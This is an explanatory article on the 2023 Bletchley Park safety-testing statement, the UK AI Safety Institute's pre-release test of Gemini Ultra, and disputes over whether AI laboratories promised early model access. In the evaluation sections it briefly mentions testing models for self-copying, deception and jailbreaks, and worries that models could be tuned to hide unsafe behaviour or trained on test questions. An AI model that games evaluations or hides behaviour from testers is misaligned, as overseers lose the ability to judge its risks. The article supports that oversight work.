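# Google DeepMind, the Bletchley Park testing agreement and the UK AI Safety Institute's early access to Gemini

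## What Google DeepMind agreed to at Bletchley Park

Google DeepMind, a London-based AI laboratory owned by the American company Google, develops the Gemini family of general-purpose AI models. On 2 November 2023 it took part in a session on the safety testing of new AI models at a summit the British government held at Bletchley Park. The government published a statement of the session's outcomes the same day. Ministers presented the statement as an agreement by the companies to let governments test their models before release, and much of the later criticism of AI companies over such testing relies on that description.

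The models at issue were frontier models, general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. In 2023 the usual example was GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and the prime minister's representative for the summit, explained the government's concern to MPs on 8 November, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected the models of 2024 to have had 10 to 100 times that investment. More investment had so far come with more capability, but nobody, including the developers, could tell beforehand what a particular model would be able to do, and by default each new one would be released to a very wide public.

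OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, mostly with its own staff. Clifford thought this was responsible, but not enough and unlikely to last. He argued that private companies don't know enough about the gravest cyber and biological threats to test for them properly. He also thought OpenAI could spend six months on testing only because it had no serious rival at the time. With rivals, each month of testing would delay getting customers. Emran Mian, a senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, added that companies should not be "marking their own homework", and that the science of evaluating models was so new that it needed public money.

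Sunak's government launched the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) on the day of the testing session, out of an existing Frontier AI Taskforce. Mian put its funding at £100 million over two financial years. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its job, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was to test new kinds of frontier AI before and after release. Pre-deployment testing means looking for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before the public can use a model. AISI "is not a regulator", as the government put it in a letter that UK Parliament published, and it had no power to demand a model for this testing, so it needed the companies to agree.

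### The June 2023 access pledge

On 12 June 2023, months before the Bletchley Park summit, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), announced in his *PM London Tech Week speech* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He also said he was proud that Google had chosen to bring its whole AI division together in Britain under Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's British chief executive.

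Early access presumably means access before release, but because the pledge was for early "or" priority access, a laboratory could also keep it by putting government researchers first in line for a model already on sale. A week after the speech, The Next Web reported in *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share. Five months later, Clifford told MPs that the government and the three laboratories were still negotiating the access agreements, which he called hugely complex because of the commercial secrets, intellectual property and security involved.

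### The text of 2 November

The testing statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing: Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes* (2023), is a chair's short account of a meeting and lists the participants in its first sentence. It is separate from the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks that 28 countries, including China, and the European Union had endorsed the day before, without companies as parties. China was not a party to the testing statement, and Clifford told MPs that this was the plan from the start because the session was for like-minded governments and the companies that operate in their jurisdictions.

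The list names ten countries and the European Union, followed by ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Clifford spoke of nine companies because he counted Google and Google DeepMind as one. Infosecurity Magazine reported eight because it also left out xAI. The separate listing doesn't change what either company agreed to, but it means Google DeepMind cannot say that only its parent company attended.

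In the opening sentence of the text, the participants "recognised the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI within their countries" to collaborate on testing the next generation of models against national security, safety and societal risks. Recognising that something is important is much weaker than undertaking to do it. The later verbs are similar. Participants "announced a shared objective", "noted", "acknowledged", "welcomed" and, near the end, "expressed the shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice together. The words "agree", "commit" and "access" do not appear in the text.

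The main content of the document is five points that the participants acknowledged. One is that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, including for harmful capabilities, but it does not specify who should assess them. The next is the closest the document comes to placing an obligation on companies. It says that developers have a responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing, "through evaluations, transparency, and other appropriate measures", and to find the technical means of reducing risks. A company could do all of this with its own employees.

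The other three points concern governments. They recognise an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", both before and after deployment. They plan to invest in their own capacity for testing, depending on their circumstances, and to work with one another and share results, where they can do so securely, with other countries where a model will be deployed. A further list covers best practice, staff exchanges, joint research and, in due course, shared standards. Britain's own contribution is AISI, whose first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024. This is the most concrete commitment in the statement, and it falls to the British government, though it may not be binding.

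Under the statement, governments are to ensure external evaluations only of frontier models "developed within their countries", under local law. Read strictly, this leaves the testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models mainly to the United States, with Britain collaborating where appropriate, although the statement also preserves governments' responsibility to protect their citizens wherever a model is deployed. Google DeepMind was the only company on the list with its headquarters in Britain, so the phrase gives AISI a stronger claim to test its models than any other company's. That claim is imperfect because the text contains no rule for a model that a London laboratory and its Californian parent build together.

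In the document, no company promises to give AISI or any other government body a particular model at a particular time, or makes a general promise to do so for all models.

### What ministers and officials said it meant

The government described the agreement in stronger terms from the first afternoon. Closing the summit, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would work together on testing new models before release. He said it rested on "a series of principles", but he also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". Nothing in the published statement corresponds to that. He may have been referring to a separate understanding, perhaps an extension of the June pledge, but if so, neither he nor the companies published it.

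The UK government's press release of the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, says in one paragraph that governments and companies have "agreed a ground-breaking plan", but in the next only that they have "recognised" their roles. Journalists at the closing press conference noticed that nothing obliged the companies to carry out the plan. LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023), a Press Association report, calls the agreement "non-binding". Asked about this, Sunak said that governments had to move faster than legislation could, though binding requirements would probably be necessary in the end.

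A week later two ministers described the outcome to Parliament. The written version, in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), says companies had agreed to "support the next iteration of their models to undergo appropriate independent evaluation and testing", which could mean testing by a private firm. A later paragraph goes further and welcomes "commitments" from the companies present to work with AISI so that it could test their frontier models before deployment. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, went further still in the Commons, telling MPs that the summit had secured "Government-led testing pre-deployment" and assuring them that such testing would take place for the models due within six months, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). Matt Rodda, for the Labour opposition, pointed out that all the commitments were voluntary and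 asked what would happen if a company stopped co-operating, and Donelan's reply did not include a mechanism for dealing with that.

Clifford's evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee is the fullest official account and probably the most useful, since he had worked on the summit and was asked directly about the agreement. He said the companies had agreed to work with governments, including national security bodies, to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. Asked whether developers had agreed to provide full access, he referred MPs to the statement, where he said they would find an agreement to provide access consistent with such testing. The statement does not say this, at least not in those terms. Clifford said all nine companies had "signed up". He added that this was not a law and that in theory they could "renege and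 walk away from it tomorrow", though the government believed they were acting in good faith.

Two years later, developers still had no legal obligation to share models for evaluation (Hersey, 2025, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*).

The broad description became standard in Westminster. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the committee that had questioned Clifford, said in May 2024 that the summit had produced an agreement that developers "would submit new models" to AISI, as quoted in UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*. That month, AISI also referred to "the testing agreement at Bletchley" and said the leading companies had shown real engagement since.

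### Google DeepMind's own account

Google DeepMind's published statements are much more reserved. Six days before the testing session, it had released a long description of its safety practices, as other large developers did, in response to a request from Donelan. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* notes that the practices the government was encouraging were a point of reference rather than mandatory policy.

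In that document Google DeepMind (2023) used "frontier" for the coming generation of models, which it hoped would far exceed existing ones. It wrote that it was working with the Taskforce on "structured model access for selected researchers" and on better evaluations, and that it was giving outsiders structured access to "one of our leading models". It also described using external evaluators and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to get independent assessments. But the company did not name the model, say that the access came before release, or commit to repeating the arrangement for later models. Its tests for dangerous capabilities, including in biosecurity and cybersecurity, were still in development, and it said they might be appropriate for future launches.

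In the government's press releases from the summit, Hassabis said that safety tests would take a collective effort by governments, industry and civil society, and that he was "excited to see the UK launch the AI Safety Institute". He did not mention access to models, and neither did Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who looked forward to "partnering closely" with the institute, or Sam Altman of OpenAI, who looked forward to working with it. In its launch announcement, the government named one company, Google DeepMind, among those "agreeing to partner with the institute", but did not explain what partnership involved.

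Google DeepMind's later statements do not establish what it promised at Bletchley. In *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit*, written for the company, Lue (2024) listed Bletchley's achievements as the Declaration, the new safety institutes and an international scientific report, and left out the testing statement. Eighteen months later, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company had partnered with AISI since November 2023 "to test our most capable models". This describes what the company had done, and it would also be true if the tests took place after release.

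### The dispute over whether there was a commitment

Few people noticed the mismatch between the text and its reputation until the spring of 2024, when a news report that most of the leading laboratories had not given AISI early access led people to accuse them of breaking their word. In *RobertM's Shortform*, on LessWrong, a web forum with many readers in AI safety, RobertM asked what the companies had promised. He had at first found only an ambiguous remark by Sunak, who had reasons to overstate his success. When he tracked down the official document, he could find no affirmative commitment by the named companies to submit future models to AISI. He worried that if campaigners punish companies for breaking promises they never made, companies will have less reason to care about the ones they do make.

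Nobody in the thread produced a text that refuted him. One commenter had heard from many people in AI policy, including some at AISI, that the companies had made such commitments, and thought the companies very likely knew this. In this view, a laboratory that knows the government is counting on access to its models, and says nothing to keep its options open, deserves some disappointment but not the accusation that it broke an explicit promise. Others were more forgiving, arguing that a company may find it awkward to correct the record during negotiations or to contradict a prime minister in public, and that it can hardly have a duty to rebut every rumour.

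A similar argument took place in the comments on a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The Center had written that leading laboratories "committed to sharing their models before deployment" with AISI. After readers asked for evidence, it changed the opening to describe what Sunak had announced. One commenter thought there had probably been a verbal or handshake agreement, and that some laboratories had violated its spirit but no specific written commitment. Another suspected there had been nothing beyond the summit session, "devoid of specific commitments". Someone replied that, in that case, it was odd that none of the companies had said so when reporters asked.

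RobertM is right about the text. The companies' silence is decent evidence that they knew how the government understood them, but weaker evidence that they had agreed to it, because staying silent did them no harm and a denial would have embarrassed their host.

Google DeepMind can be held to two standards. The narrow one, based on the published wording, requires it to test its own new models for dangerous capabilities before and after release, be reasonably open about it, and collaborate with governments on testing in some form. The June pledge adds early or priority access to some models for research. No single launch could breach this, because the text doesn't specify models or dates. The broad standard, Clifford's, requires Google DeepMind to let government testers examine each new generation for extreme risks before release, with enough access to do so properly. A launch without that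 would be a breach, but would have no legal consequences.

Even the broad standard leaves a lot unspecified. Clifford did not say how many days or weeks the testers should have, or whether an upgrade between generations counts as a new model. He also did not say that a company must wait for the results or act on them. The statement mentions sharing results only between governments, so under either standard Google DeepMind could do everything it had agreed to without the public learning that a test had taken place.

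## The test of Gemini Ultra before its release

Google announced its first Gemini models on 6 December 2023, as ITPro's *Google Gemini shows tech giant is still in the generative AI race* reported. This was less than five weeks after the testing session at Bletchley Park, so Gemini was an early test of how the companies would cooperate in practice.

Gemini came in three sizes. Nano ran on Android phones. Pro went into Google's chatbot, Bard, on the day of the announcement. This version of Bard was available in more than 170 countries, but not in Britain or the European Union, where Google was still talking to regulators. Google held back Ultra, the largest model, until early 2024. By Google's own figures, Ultra beat GPT-4 on 30 of 32 benchmarks, while Pro beat the older GPT-3.5 on six of eight. Ultra was therefore the only one of the three with a good claim to be a frontier model.

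### The dates

According to *Google releases new AI model with claim it can outperform ChatGPT* (Milmo, 2023), Google said at the announcement that it was discussing tests of Ultra with AISI. Hassabis said, "We're discussing with them how we want them to do that", which suggests that Google expected a large say in the arrangements. Pro and Nano would not be tested, because the tests were for frontier models. He also said that Google would share the results of its external red-teaming of Ultra with the US government, in line with an executive order President Biden had issued in October. AISI, by contrast, was still negotiating to run its own tests.

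Google released Pro and Nano to the public that same day, so AISI almost certainly did not test either model before its release. Google DeepMind had written in October that it was giving outsiders access to one of its leading models. That model could in principle have been an early Gemini, but no evidence shows that it was.

A week later, on 13 December, Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that AISI had evaluated some earlier models but not the next generation, "because they are not ready to be evaluated yet". She named no models, but she probably meant Ultra among others, because she expected the next generation within six months and Google had promised Ultra for early 2024. If so, AISI had not started evaluating Ultra by then.

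On 5 February 2024, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, gave the first official confirmation that early testing had begun. He wrote in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024): "We have started pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies." He did not name the models or the companies. That week, the Financial Times's sources said that AISI was already testing existing and unreleased models, including Gemini Ultra, according to *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*, MSPoweruser's summary of the newspaper's report. Most of the newspaper's report concerned the companies' complaints about AISI's timetable.

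Google released Ultra on 8 February. Early on the morning of 7 February, London time, the Indian news site LatestLY (2024) carried an account of the Financial Times report. If the newspaper's sources were right, AISI was therefore testing Ultra at least a day before the public could use it.

The test can have lasted at most 64 days before release, from 6 December to 8 February. If Donelan's answer covered Ultra, the maximum falls to 57 days, including Christmas. The public evidence does not establish a minimum, and is consistent with anything from a few days of testing to two months. By comparison, OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4.

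### How AISI reached the model

When Sunak announced the June 2023 pledge, his officials had agreed the wording with the laboratories but not the technical details of access, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the fullest account of the negotiations. They did not yet know whether the companies would hand over model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and allow whoever holds them to run, study and alter it. A company might instead put its model on government computers secure enough for questions about nuclear secrets or bioweapons, or just provide a link to a model on its own servers, where its staff could watch what the testers did.

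The government asked for the weights, and the laboratories refused to consider it. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. They also feared that if one government obtained the weights, others would ask for them, including undemocratic ones. Officials soon decided that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface and dropped the request, which they privately conceded had been a mistake. TIME also reports that they thought it more important to keep the laboratories friendly than to press them and risk losing access altogether, which may have been another reason to drop the request.

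On 8 November, before Ultra was announced, Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the government was not asking for full weights "at this stage". He said that, as a general rule, governments should be able to test a model in whatever form the public will get it. If a company offers a model through a chatbot, testers need at least the chatbot. If it also lets customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data, testers need to test that too, and if it publishes the whole model, they need the whole model. Under this rule, AISI could examine the chatbot version of Ultra without the weights. The rule works well enough for misuse by ordinary customers, but it does not address the risk that someone steals the weights and removes the safeguards.

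Because the tests ran on the companies' own servers, some researchers worried that a company could see the government's questions and adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. According to TIME, the two sides settled on a compromise in which the laboratories would keep no logs of AISI's tests and would not require individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers would not type classified information into the models. Clifford had already mentioned "logging-free access" to MPs in November, and said a further benefit was that AISI's inputs would not be used in any future version of a model.

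The arrangement depends a good deal on trust, since an outside tester cannot easily confirm that a company is keeping no logs. Without a record of the session, Google DeepMind would know only what AISI chose to share about any weakness that testers found in Ultra.

The ban on classified inputs made the most serious tests difficult. When a tester checks whether a model could help someone work with a dangerous virus, a precise question might reveal which steps the government regards as hard, and that may itself be secret. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind until AISI recruited him that winter, explained the workaround to TIME. The tester picks a harmless virus and asks for the same kind of help, such as designing an advanced experiment or giving detailed advice. If the model does this well for the harmless virus, Irving argued, it can do it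 for the dangerous one.

The inference depends on the skill being general. It is strongest for laboratory technique and troubleshooting, which carry over from one organism to another, and weaker for problems that depend on facts specific to the dangerous virus. The method also measures only ability. Testers have to examine a model's safeguards separately, because a model that answers a question about a harmless virus might refuse the dangerous version.

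According to TIME, AISI used tests of this kind on Ultra.

### What AISI was looking for

The day after Ultra's release, the AI Safety Institute (2024) published an account of its approach to evaluations. Its pre-deployment testing would cover four areas:

- **Misuse**, meaning how far a model lowers the barriers to chemical, biological or cyber attacks.
- **Societal impacts**, such as the effects on people of dealing with these systems and the tasks they use them for.
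- **Autonomous systems**, including whether a model can copy itself online, deceive people or build a more capable model.
- **Safeguards**, meaning how well a model's protections stand up to attempts to get round them.

AISI described four methods, which need different amounts of time. Automated question sets are quick but shallow, and mainly show where to test further. In red-teaming, experts probe the model's abilities and try to break its safeguards. Human uplift studies measure how much more a would-be attacker can do with the model than with existing tools such as web search. In agent evaluations, the model is given tools, such as a web browser, and works through longer tasks on its own. AISI has not said which methods it used on Ultra, but the first two are the easiest to fit into a window of nine weeks or less. An uplift study would have been hard to finish in that time because it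 needs human participants and a comparison group.

The test seems to have emphasised misuse. The Financial Times's sources described a focus on it, particularly in cybersecurity, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* reported that AISI had allocated £1 million for capabilities to test jailbreaking (getting a chatbot to ignore its safeguards) and spear-phishing (targeted attacks by email). Societal impacts probably played a smaller part, because AISI had only just recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to run that work, and said he would lead it "ahead of the next model evaluations". AISI had 23 technical researchers in total at the time.

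### The reported result

The test's outcome did not become public for almost a year. In January 2025 TIME, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that AISI had tested 16 models and that Gemini Ultra was one of at least three tested before their public launch. Two of those people said the Gemini Ultra test had found no significant previously unknown risks.

Sources told the Financial Times in February 2024 that testing was under way on an unreleased model, so TIME was not quite right to present the Ultra test as previously unreported eleven months later. TIME added that AISI had tested the model before launch, and described what the institute found. The two reports are consistent, but they may not be independent confirmations, since both relied on anonymous sources and some of the same people could have spoken to both.

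Google DeepMind came closest to confirming the test at the time in a comment to the Financial Times. LatestLY paraphrased the comment as saying that the British government had access to the company's capable models for research and safety purposes. This is close to the wording of the June pledge, and it would be true even if the government had access only to models already on sale. TIME relied only on its three sources for the Ultra test. The other two early tests it named, of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are better supported because both companies disclosed them in documents published at launch.

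The finding of "no significant previously unknown risks" leaves open whether Ultra had risks that were already known. In work done before the Bletchley summit, the AI Safety Institute had found that users could break a language model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting, and that more sophisticated methods took only a couple of hours. It had also given a series of models 101 microbiology questions and seen accuracy rise from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The two sources' description would still be accurate if Ultra was as easy to jailbreak as other models, or somewhat better at microbiology, because those risks were already known.

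AISI also could not declare Ultra safe. Irving told TIME that the science of evaluation is not strong enough to rule out all risks with confidence, and that with the access AISI then had, some of the necessary experiments could be done only inside the laboratories. The institute lacked the staff and equipment to study model weights even if a company had offered them. Irving said AISI might ask for weights again, "more intensely", if it came to need them. Under its own policy, the institute does not designate any system as "safe", gives its feedback without warranty and is not responsible for a developer's decision to release.

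Google DeepMind was therefore free to launch Ultra whatever AISI found. A government spokesperson told the Financial Times that AISI would share findings with developers "as appropriate" and would expect them to act on any risks before launching (Gale, 2024, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*). Ultra launched at most a few days later. Unless AISI had already reported its main findings, Google would have had little time to act on them.

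Several facts needed to judge how serious the test was have not been made public. Neither side has said how long it lasted or which version of Ultra AISI examined. Developers often keep adjusting a model until launch, so AISI may have tested a different version from the one customers received. It is also unclear whether the safeguards were on. A thorough evaluation would cover both conditions, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do, while testing without safeguards does not show how well the public product is protected. AISI has not published its results on Ultra, and neither it nor Google DeepMind has said whether the company changed anything because of them. This is typical of AISI, which keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare for them and publishes only a selection of its results. According to TIME, AISI also often does not disclose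 whether companies acted on its findings, citing security and intellectual property.

### The unnamed model in the Budget

HM Treasury's *Spring Budget 2024* (2024), published on 6 March, a month after Ultra's release, said that AISI had conducted the first evaluations by any government of "frontier AI models before and after release". It did not name the models. The plural could mean that AISI had tested several models before release, or that it had tested one before release and others after.

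In May the AI Safety Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024) mostly settled this. Referring back to the Budget, Hogarth wrote that "we ran our tests on a frontier model before it was deployed". The passage mentions only one model, again unnamed.

The model was very probably Ultra. Of the three early tests that TIME identified, only Ultra's fits the date, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024 and o1 later that year. Ultra is also the only unreleased model named in accounts of the Financial Times report. The main alternative based on timing is Anthropic's Claude 3, which came out two days before the Budget, but neither the Financial Times's sources nor TIME's mentioned an early test of it. TIME counted "at least three" early tests, so there may have been a fourth.

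In February, however, Hogarth had written of testing "models from leading AI companies", in the plural. He may have been counting tests that AISI had started but did not finish before release, or he may have been writing loosely. If his later use of the singular was exact, the British government had completed pre-deployment tests of only this one model by the time of the Budget, and it came from the only company on the Bletchley list with its headquarters in London.

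The evidence for early access does not cover the other first Gemini models, Pro and Nano, or their immediate successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google had excluded Pro and Nano from the start. TIME did not name Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google announced a week after releasing Ultra, among the models that AISI received before launch.

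## The April 2024 report that only Google DeepMind had given access

Companies were already complaining about AISI's testing before Google released Ultra. According to Gale, people close to the companies told the Financial Times in early February 2024 that the companies wanted AISI to hurry up, say how long its tests would take and explain what would happen if it found a fault. The same people pointed out that no law required a company to change or delay a product because of a test.

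Hogarth replied on LinkedIn that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released", and that AISI was putting this into practice. The government spokesperson told the newspaper that developers should act on any risks before launching, and welcomed "ongoing access" to the most capable models as one of the key agreements the companies had signed up to at the summit. The companies therefore knew what the government hoped they would do after a bad result, but not how long they would have to wait for a result or whether launching anyway would have consequences.

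AISI's capacity was also limited. Marc Warner, chief executive of the London AI company Faculty, warned in the Guardian that a backlog could develop if the government tried to test everything itself, and AISI acknowledged that it would have to focus on the most advanced systems. On 6 February Donelan told peers that AISI would identify risks in new models so that developers could fix them, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024). This protects people at launch only if the tests finish before then, but a laboratory with several rivals has a strong incentive not to wait. Donelan would not give a "running commentary" on which models AISI was testing, because some information was commercially sensitive.

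On 17 April Greg Clark, the chair of the Commons committee, raised the issue again. Leading developers were about to release more sophisticated models, and he asked Donelan whether AISI had had access to them, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park", and whether developers had made the changes AISI requested. Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024) records her reply that AISI was the first institute in the world to test models both before and after deployment, in line with the Bletchley agreement. She again declined to name models. She said the government expected "relevant action" where AISI found risks and was committed to holding developers to account. She did not say whether any developer had changed anything, and her answer about testing would have been accurate even if AISI had tested only one model early.

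### What Politico reported

Two days later Politico reported that Sunak was struggling to put his testing deal into practice. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) summarises the report as saying that only Google DeepMind had allowed access to its Gemini model for pre-release testing, while Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet granted access to unreleased models. Politico cited four people close to the matter for its claim about OpenAI and Meta, which were both about to release new models. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March and, according to the Center for AI Safety, had not given AISI time to test them first.

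Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, told Politico that AI companies could not be "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the US AI Safety Institute. His argument has some merit. Under the Bletchley statement, governments were to ensure that models developed in their own countries were tested, and Britain and the United States had announced a partnership on AI safety at the start of April.

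But the only joint test that the committee mentions from that announcement was to be on a publicly accessible model, so it would not have given Britain early access. The American institute was also still arranging its own access. It signed agreements for pre-deployment access with OpenAI and Anthropic only in August, according to TIME, which mentions no such agreement with Meta. The relationship Clegg was pointing to probably did not yet include early access either.

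Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that "pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." He also said that Anthropic was working with AISI on how governments might do such testing. The Center for AI Safety quoted the first remark and left out the second, which made Anthropic sound more dismissive than it was. Others at the AI companies worried that testing could leak the companies' intellectual property or delay releases.

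These difficulties were real, as the long negotiations over model weights and logging had shown. But Google DeepMind faced most of them too, and AISI still managed to test Ultra. The difficulties explain why access took time better than they explain why the other three laboratories were behind Google DeepMind.

Google DeepMind seems not to have commented publicly on the report. Its February comment to the Financial Times was still the closest it had come to a statement on the subject. It had little reason to say more, since Politico had made it look better than its competitors.

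### Whether the report was right

The claim about Gemini is well supported, at least for Ultra. But Politico reported only that Google DeepMind had given some early access, which could mean anything from a few days with an unfinished version to a full evaluation. Others soon dropped this qualification. The Center for AI Safety wrote that Google DeepMind had "given pre-deployment access", and the committee referred to access for pre-release testing. Neither phrase is false for Ultra, but readers could easily take either to mean that AISI had received everything it needed, or that it had tested the whole Gemini family.

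The claims about the other laboratories also became more certain as they were repeated. Computer Weekly, in *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, wrote that three of the four major developers had "failed to provide the agreed pre-release access", although the existence of such an agreement was disputed. The committee wrote "if true" about AISI's lack of access, but *MPs on AI*, Rowe's article on the committee's findings for Professional Security Magazine, stated the lack of access as a fact.

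The word "only" is the hardest part of Politico's claim to check. An OpenAI employee could know that OpenAI had shared nothing with AISI, but few people outside AISI would have known what every laboratory had shared. Politico's four sources may have included such people, but they are anonymous, so readers can't tell.

In the online debate over what the companies had promised at Bletchley, one commenter disputed the Politico article. The commenter reported hearing privately, from people at AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, that the article was "very wrong" and that Google DeepMind was not the only laboratory sharing models before deployment. The commenter did not name the other laboratory, and said it was hard to share more because information about unreleased models is secret.

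This account is second-hand and anonymous, so on its own it is weaker evidence than a news report with four sources. It deserves some weight because people at AISI were well placed to know, and because the secrecy it describes would have prevented a public correction. Knowing that a new model exists, and when it will launch, is useful to competitors. To rebut Politico, a laboratory would have had to reveal that it had a new model far enough along to test. AISI could not have defended the laboratory without breaking the confidence its access depended on. But a laboratory that had shared nothing could also have kept quiet and cited the need for secrecy.

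AISI's own published evidence favours Politico's account of completed tests, because Hogarth's May report mentioned only one model tested before deployment. Jack Clark's remarks are also consistent with that account, since he could easily have rebutted it if AISI had tested Claude 3 before its launch.

Both accounts could still be largely right. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, so Anthropic may already have been sharing an early version, or preparing to, when the article appeared or soon afterwards. In that case, AISI would have finished pre-release testing only on Google DeepMind's model, though it had been offered at least one other. This is a guess, but it fits everyone's public statements. Politico was probably right about the models that had already come out, but its account of the other laboratories' willingness to cooperate is much less certain.

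### The government's answers

AISI first commented publicly after the article on 20 May, just before a second AI summit, in Seoul. Hogarth wrote that there had been "real engagement from the leading companies in the field on our pre-deployment testing", and that AISI would share more in due course. This does not contradict Politico, because "engagement" could mean either handing over a model or holding meetings about doing so.

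He also described the Bletchley outcome more cautiously than he had in February, saying that the leading companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations", although he still referred to a "testing agreement" elsewhere in the same document.

That day AISI published its first test results, for five models that were already available to the public. Computer Weekly reported that all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks and that several had PhD-level knowledge of chemistry and biology. None could carry out longer, more complex tasks without human oversight. AISI declined to name the models or their developers, so its secrecy extended beyond unannounced launches.

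The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its report on 28 May, with a general election approaching. It was concerned that a lack of early access would undermine AISI's mission and its ability to increase public trust in AI. It asked the government to confirm which models AISI had tested before deployment, what the tests involved, what the results were, and whether developers had made changes as a result or refused to. It also asked the government to list the models AISI had been unable to access, with the reasons, and to name any company that had refused access.

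The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was less consistent about whether a refusal would break a promise. It wrote in its recommendation that refusing access would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley, but its summary referred to "the promised independent assessment" as though the promise were settled. The demand for information did not depend on a promise, because Parliament could reasonably ask what a publicly funded institute had been able to test.

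The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology did not respond when a journalist asked whether it had tested all the models the companies had agreed to provide, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. Sunak then lost the election, leaving the question to Keir Starmer's Labour government.

Labour did not reply until 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the committee's report. The reply is easy to miss because the inquiry's list of government responses, in UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, contains only the November 2023 reply to an earlier interim report. Parliament lists the January 2025 reply separately, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025).

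Two law firms' summaries suggest that the government did not give the committee the account it had asked for. Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, written for Burges Salmon, reports the government as saying that AISI was working with multiple developers but that it could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive. Wiggin's *Governance of AI* adds that work was continuing on "securing access agreements" with developers for testing before and after deployment. Fourteen months after Bletchley, then, the government was still negotiating at least some of the access that ministers had presented as agreed. Neither firm reports that the government named a model, or a company that had refused.

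Commercial sensitivity is a good reason not to discuss a model before its launch, but a weaker one afterwards, especially if the developer has already disclosed the test. Anthropic and OpenAI had by then disclosed the tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, so the government could have confirmed them without revealing anything new. TIME named both models, along with Ultra, six days after the government's reply. The government may have had better grounds for withholding the findings, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers.

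The policy has not changed much since. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI access to their most recent models before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, answered, in a phrase Donelan had used almost two years before, that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it is testing or can access. He cited commercial and security sensitivities (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

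### The case against voluntary access

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group that studies data and AI, saw the voluntary arrangement itself as a problem. In a blog post of 17 May 2024, which Computer Weekly summarised, it argued that such an arrangement prevents AISI from getting effective access and affects how tests are designed. Evaluators had told its researchers that current practice suits companies better than the public or regulators, because companies have commercial reasons to look for risks to their reputation rather than risks to society.

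Even with access, AISI could not stop the release of an unsafe model or require more testing first. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that a testing regime "is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". It was also sceptical of how much testing a model in isolation can show. Developers can train a model on the test questions or choose evaluations on which it does well, and a small later change can alter its behaviour or override its safety features. A model's effects also depend on where and how people use it.

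AISI had written that it was "acutely aware" of the possible gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in the world. This answers part of the criticism of testing, but not the criticism that AISI lacks powers. Irving more or less conceded the latter to TIME, saying that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the laboratories and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime".

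In September the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) added that evaluators without existing relationships with companies had limited access to models. AISI's early experience partly fits this pattern. Google DeepMind, the first laboratory to let AISI test a model before release, was based in London, and AISI's chief scientist had recently worked at the company. That may have made cooperation easier, though nobody involved has said so.

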